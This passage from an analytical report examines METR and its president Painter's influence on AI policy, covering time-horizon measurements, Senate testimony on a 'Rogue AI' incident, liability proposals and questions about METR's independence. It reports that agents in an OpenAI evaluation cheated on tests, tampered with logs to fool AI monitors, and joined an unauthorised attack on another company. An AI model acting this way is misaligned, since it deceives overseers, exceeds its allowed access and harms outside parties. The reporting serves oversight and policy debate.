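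The two sets of figures cover different models and tasks, and OpenAI's are its own estimates. Both also show rapid progress, since the same two success rates were 23% and 13% in March. But Naam has a good case against treating METR's hours as hours of a researcher's job. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member drew the opposite lesson from Opus 4.6. Their earlier forecasts now looked much too conservative, and they guessed that by the end of the year agents would have horizons of over 100 hours on the sorts of software tasks METR uses. Both writers could be right, because a model can improve enormously on tidy tasks and still struggle in a company's systems.

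### Is measurement falling behind?

Painter discussed this problem on the Commonplace podcast in April 2026. According to the programme's description, he and the host considered what will happen when AI capabilities "outpace our ability to measure them", the difficulty of testing for sabotage, and computing and organisational limits. Commonplace also describes the time horizon as a measure of autonomy. METR warns against this kind of shorthand in its own explanation, though the wording may not be Painter's.

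Later events have supported the worry. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, using five tasks over ten business days of access, and concentrated on whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. One task was a version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR called the evaluation preliminary and said it wasn't meant to check whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on the final text.

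The latest time-horizon update, from 20 November, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Digg's summary put the doubling time at 3.6 months, compared with about seven months in METR's first estimate, which was made in March 2025 and based on models going back to 2019.

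Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relayed a report by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models through trial and error on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. This is much harder for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, said he wasn't surprised by the results and that much more work was needed.

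This makes "measurement is falling behind" true in two ways. METR is running out of checkable tasks that are hard enough to test models and that it can still time people doing. On tasks that need judgement, METR can still see that models fall short, but it has to rely on people's opinions to score them, which is slower and easier to dispute.

METR has partly responded by studying companies' internal data as well as setting tests. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, reports that METR's November review of Anthropic's automated research took 11 weeks and concluded that, as of October, the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and it applies to tasks that are easy to measure. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. A post that shortens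 this to "AI has doubled the pace of AI progress" would omit the range, the restriction to measurable tasks and the other causes. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, and METR admits that readers have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

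## Does the account shape policy discussion?

Painter's posts could matter to policy in three ways. People who work on AI policy might see them, others might repeat or answer them, or a government or company might change a decision because of them. There is fair evidence that people who work on AI policy can see the posts, some evidence that others repeat them, and almost none that they have changed a decision.

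### Followers, quotations and Digg's count

A copy of Painter's profile from June 2026 listed followers who work at Anthropic and OpenAI, along with policy writers and journalists. Despite its modest size, the account can therefore reach people important to AI safety policy. But X chooses which posts appear in each person's feed, so the list can't show who read a given post. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI may need the account least, because METR deals with both companies directly and Painter can raise concerns with them in meetings. It is probably more useful to journalists and policy writers, who would otherwise have to wait for METR to publish.

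Newsletter writers and forum users have quoted some of his posts. These quotations are better evidence of influence than a list of followers, because someone had to read the post and think it worth repeating, but each shows only that one writer found it useful. A reply from an official would be stronger evidence, but none seems to still exist.

In early December 2026, Digg counted 47 stories featuring Painter. Digg includes a story if one of the posts grouped under it involved him, whether he started the discussion or added a remark that nobody answered. Some of the stories are unrelated to safety policy. The count is reasonable evidence that he often joins conversations about AI news, but it doesn't measure whether he influenced them.

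METR itself uses X to publicise its work. Its progress report for March to June 2026 lists an X thread beside the Frontier Risk Report and that report's website. This makes the influence of any post hard to isolate, because a Senate aide who learns of a finding on X will probably read the report and cite it instead of the post.

No law, hearing document or company policy appears to cite one of Painter's posts as a reason for a decision. The posts may still have had some effect. An aide could have noticed him on X and suggested him as a witness, though METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face was reason enough to invite Painter, its president, to a hearing about the attack.

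### What Painter told the Senate

Painter's influence is easier to trace in Congress. On 30 September 2026 he testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs. The committee's hearing page, *Rogue AI* (2026), lists him first among the witnesses and links to his written testimony. He opened that testimony by saying that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed from AI systems.

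He then told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents during the cybersecurity evaluation, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Combined with METR's earlier figures, this means that about 12% of the agents joined the unauthorised message board and about 7%, or 700 agents, took part in the attack that broke into another company.

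Painter also said the agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and, to hide it, had spent days trying to interfere with logs and disguise how they had completed their tasks. He called the Hugging Face attack "just an offshoot" of this more ambitious goal. He said agents can now complete tasks that would take human experts days, and that they work so fast and in such numbers that people often can't supervise them in detail. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that companies therefore use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. If an agent can alter the logs, the monitor may be checking a false record. METR addressed this problem on 6 October, arguing that developers should treat the tools that record what agents do as critical to security.

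At the hearing, Painter asked the federal government and AI companies to tell the public more about what frontier models can do, how well the safeguards work, and when agents do things that nobody wanted. METR had been working on this request for some time, and the hearing brought it to a much more powerful audience. In June 2025, METR published its views on what companies should share about risk, and in July 2026 it set out the access that outside investigators would need after an incident.

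### Which senators took up the request?

Krishnan reports that several lawmakers backed Painter's call for more public reporting of incidents, but doesn't say which ones. In the other accounts, Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, came closest to backing it. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that she asked the witnesses about industry transparency and possible laws on sharing information and reporting incidents. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, raised the concern behind Painter's proposal, that policymakers don't know how many incidents there are because companies may never report many of them.

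The senators may not have got the idea from Painter. Another witness, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos, also asked Congress to update the rules for sharing information about cyberattacks. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, recommended that Congress require evaluations throughout a model's development. He also wanted developers to preserve people's ability to read a model's reasoning. Several experts wanted similar changes, so even if Congress passed a reporting law, it would be hard to credit Painter alone.

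The hearing closed without agreement on Painter's request for incident reporting or on any other next step. Several senators worried about falling behind China. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said the country was "between a rock and a hard place", and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said China wouldn't pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Painter's request avoids much of this argument because a company can report an incident without slowing its research, so it may be easier to pass than a limit on development.

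One afternoon of testimony is a small part of what senators hear about AI, and companies were also making their case to Congress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined Hawley's invitation to testify, but an OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

### Disclosure and liability

Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chairs the subcommittee, mainly wanted to make companies pay for the damage their agents cause. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said. His planned bill would make AI developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies or users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. Hawley announced the bill the day before the hearing, so Painter's testimony didn't prompt it.

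Liability applies after someone has been harmed. The victim has to discover the harm, connect it to a particular company and persuade a court. The prospect of paying damages is supposed to make developers more careful. Painter's proposal could help earlier, because if a company reports that its agents have started tampering with logs, other developers can check their own systems before anyone outside gets hurt. Nobody would have grounds to sue over an incident that stayed inside the company, but such incidents might be the most useful ones for other developers to know about.

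However, disclosure alone doesn't compensate anyone, and a company could publish an honest account of a reckless decision without paying for the harm. Hawley's bill addresses that problem better. Enforcing it would probably also require the facts that Painter wants companies to share, because recklessness depends on what a company knew and what it did next. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, encouraged Congress to go further and consider strict liability for cases of physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove that the developer was at fault.

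The two approaches could also conflict. A company that expects its incident report to become evidence in a lawsuit has a reason to write as little as possible. Congress could address this by requiring reports or by limiting how plaintiffs can use them.

Hawley was already relying on outside investigators before Painter appeared. In September he wrote to Altman that OpenAI had known its agents were misbehaving and had let them keep working for weeks. He complained that even this came only from the "limited information" OpenAI had disclosed to its "partner auditors" and allowed them to investigate, according to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*. METR had published one of the reports on the attack. This is good evidence that its kind of work reached a senator with the power to demand answers, and that he also saw its main weakness, which is that the company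 limits what auditors can examine.

### METR's other routes into policy

Painter and his colleagues have several ways to reach officials outside X. Ajeya Cotra of METR was due to speak at a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September, with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the physicist Max Tegmark as the other speakers, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Painter had also discussed the summer's incidents on the technology podcast Hard Fork, which CNAS's *The White House’s Secret AI Rules + the State of Model Alignment* (2026) listed on 7 August.

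METR also has a longer record of formal advice. It has answered US government requests for comment since June 2023, including one on proposed rules that would require developers to report on advanced models and computing clusters. Its *Response to Request for Information* (2025) dealt with the White House's AI Action Plan. Researchers can compare these submissions with the rules that agencies later adopt, though the submissions don't prove influence either. If a draft rule lacked a requirement that METR suggested and the final version included it, METR could plausibly claim some of the credit.

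Some officials work with METR more regularly. The Decoder reports that METR belongs to a consortium run by the US standards agency NIST, works with the UK AI Security Institute and gives technical support to the European AI Office. An adviser in that position can affect how an official designs a test without either of them writing about it publicly.

The clearest endorsement came from Anthropic. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "such as METR" continuing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the developer was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. The proposal shows how much standing METR has with Anthropic, and critics soon argued that this standing was a reason to distrust METR.

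### Is METR too close to the companies?

Bass (2026) made the financial case against METR in a post on X on 14 September. He wrote that Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, held Anthropic stock that had risen from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. He said the foundation pays for most of the network of groups around METR, so METR can't afford to harm Anthropic. He concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll".

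Some of Bass's claims are wrong or overstated. Bass refers to METR's "parent organizations", but METR no longer has a parent. A grant from a foundation that owns Anthropic stock also wouldn't put METR on Anthropic's payroll. The foundation could have an interest in Anthropic's success without Anthropic paying METR or being able to cut off METR's funding. Bass is right that Amodei proposed METR as an evaluator, though Amodei named it as an example.

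The stock figures come from Bass and need checking against the foundation's accounts. Even if they are correct, it matters more how much of METR's income comes from Good Ventures and whether METR could manage without it. The donors behind the roughly $71 million in commitments METR announced in August are therefore more relevant here than the growth of the foundation's portfolio. METR says the money will pay for work including risk assessments, tests of monitoring systems and investigations of incidents, so some of it will fund scrutiny of Anthropic.

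Bass's argument is also hard to test against METR's behaviour. He says METR can't risk hurting Anthropic, but also that alarming messages about AI help Anthropic by creating hype and demand for regulation. Both a reassuring review and a frightening one would therefore count as evidence of bias. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence and found that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed one of the company's own warning thresholds. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to volunteer such criticism, although a company might tolerate some because it makes the favourable findings more believable.

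According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, METR does not accept money from AI companies for its evaluations. The wiki lists METR's share of a joint project with RAND as $17 million of the $38 million raised through the Audacious Project, which pools money from large donors. METR announced that funding in October 2024. Refusing fees removes the most obvious conflict of interest, which an accountant has when paid by the client being checked. But developers can also provide free computing credits, which would save an evaluator a lot of money because running agents on long tasks is expensive. METR also depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

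Two days after Bass, SE Gyges (2026) made a better case in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. The article quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside, and SE Gyges thinks METR would probably fail that standard. METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties, but a reviewer may still go easier on a friend without noticing.

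SE Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't take away. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but banks can't remove those supervisors, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access. This objection would hold even if METR had no industry ties and only neutral donors. Closer access would also bring a security risk. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator with employee-level access to several AI companies would be a much more attractive target.

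SE Gyges goes too far in saying that the proposal looks like an attempt to evade oversight. Evaluators who can see training as it happens would learn more than ones who receive a finished report, and throwing them out would do some damage to Anthropic's reputation. But that deterrent is much weaker than a legal power to stay.

Two policy experts, Arnold and Llerena, have proposed giving that power to a federal body that could investigate serious AI incidents, compel companies to hand over documents and testimony, and bring in outside experts like METR. According to Common Dreams, they noted that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face attack did so with OpenAI's consent. Such a body would answer the objection about authority, but the government would probably still have to recruit from the same small group of specialists, many of whom know each other.
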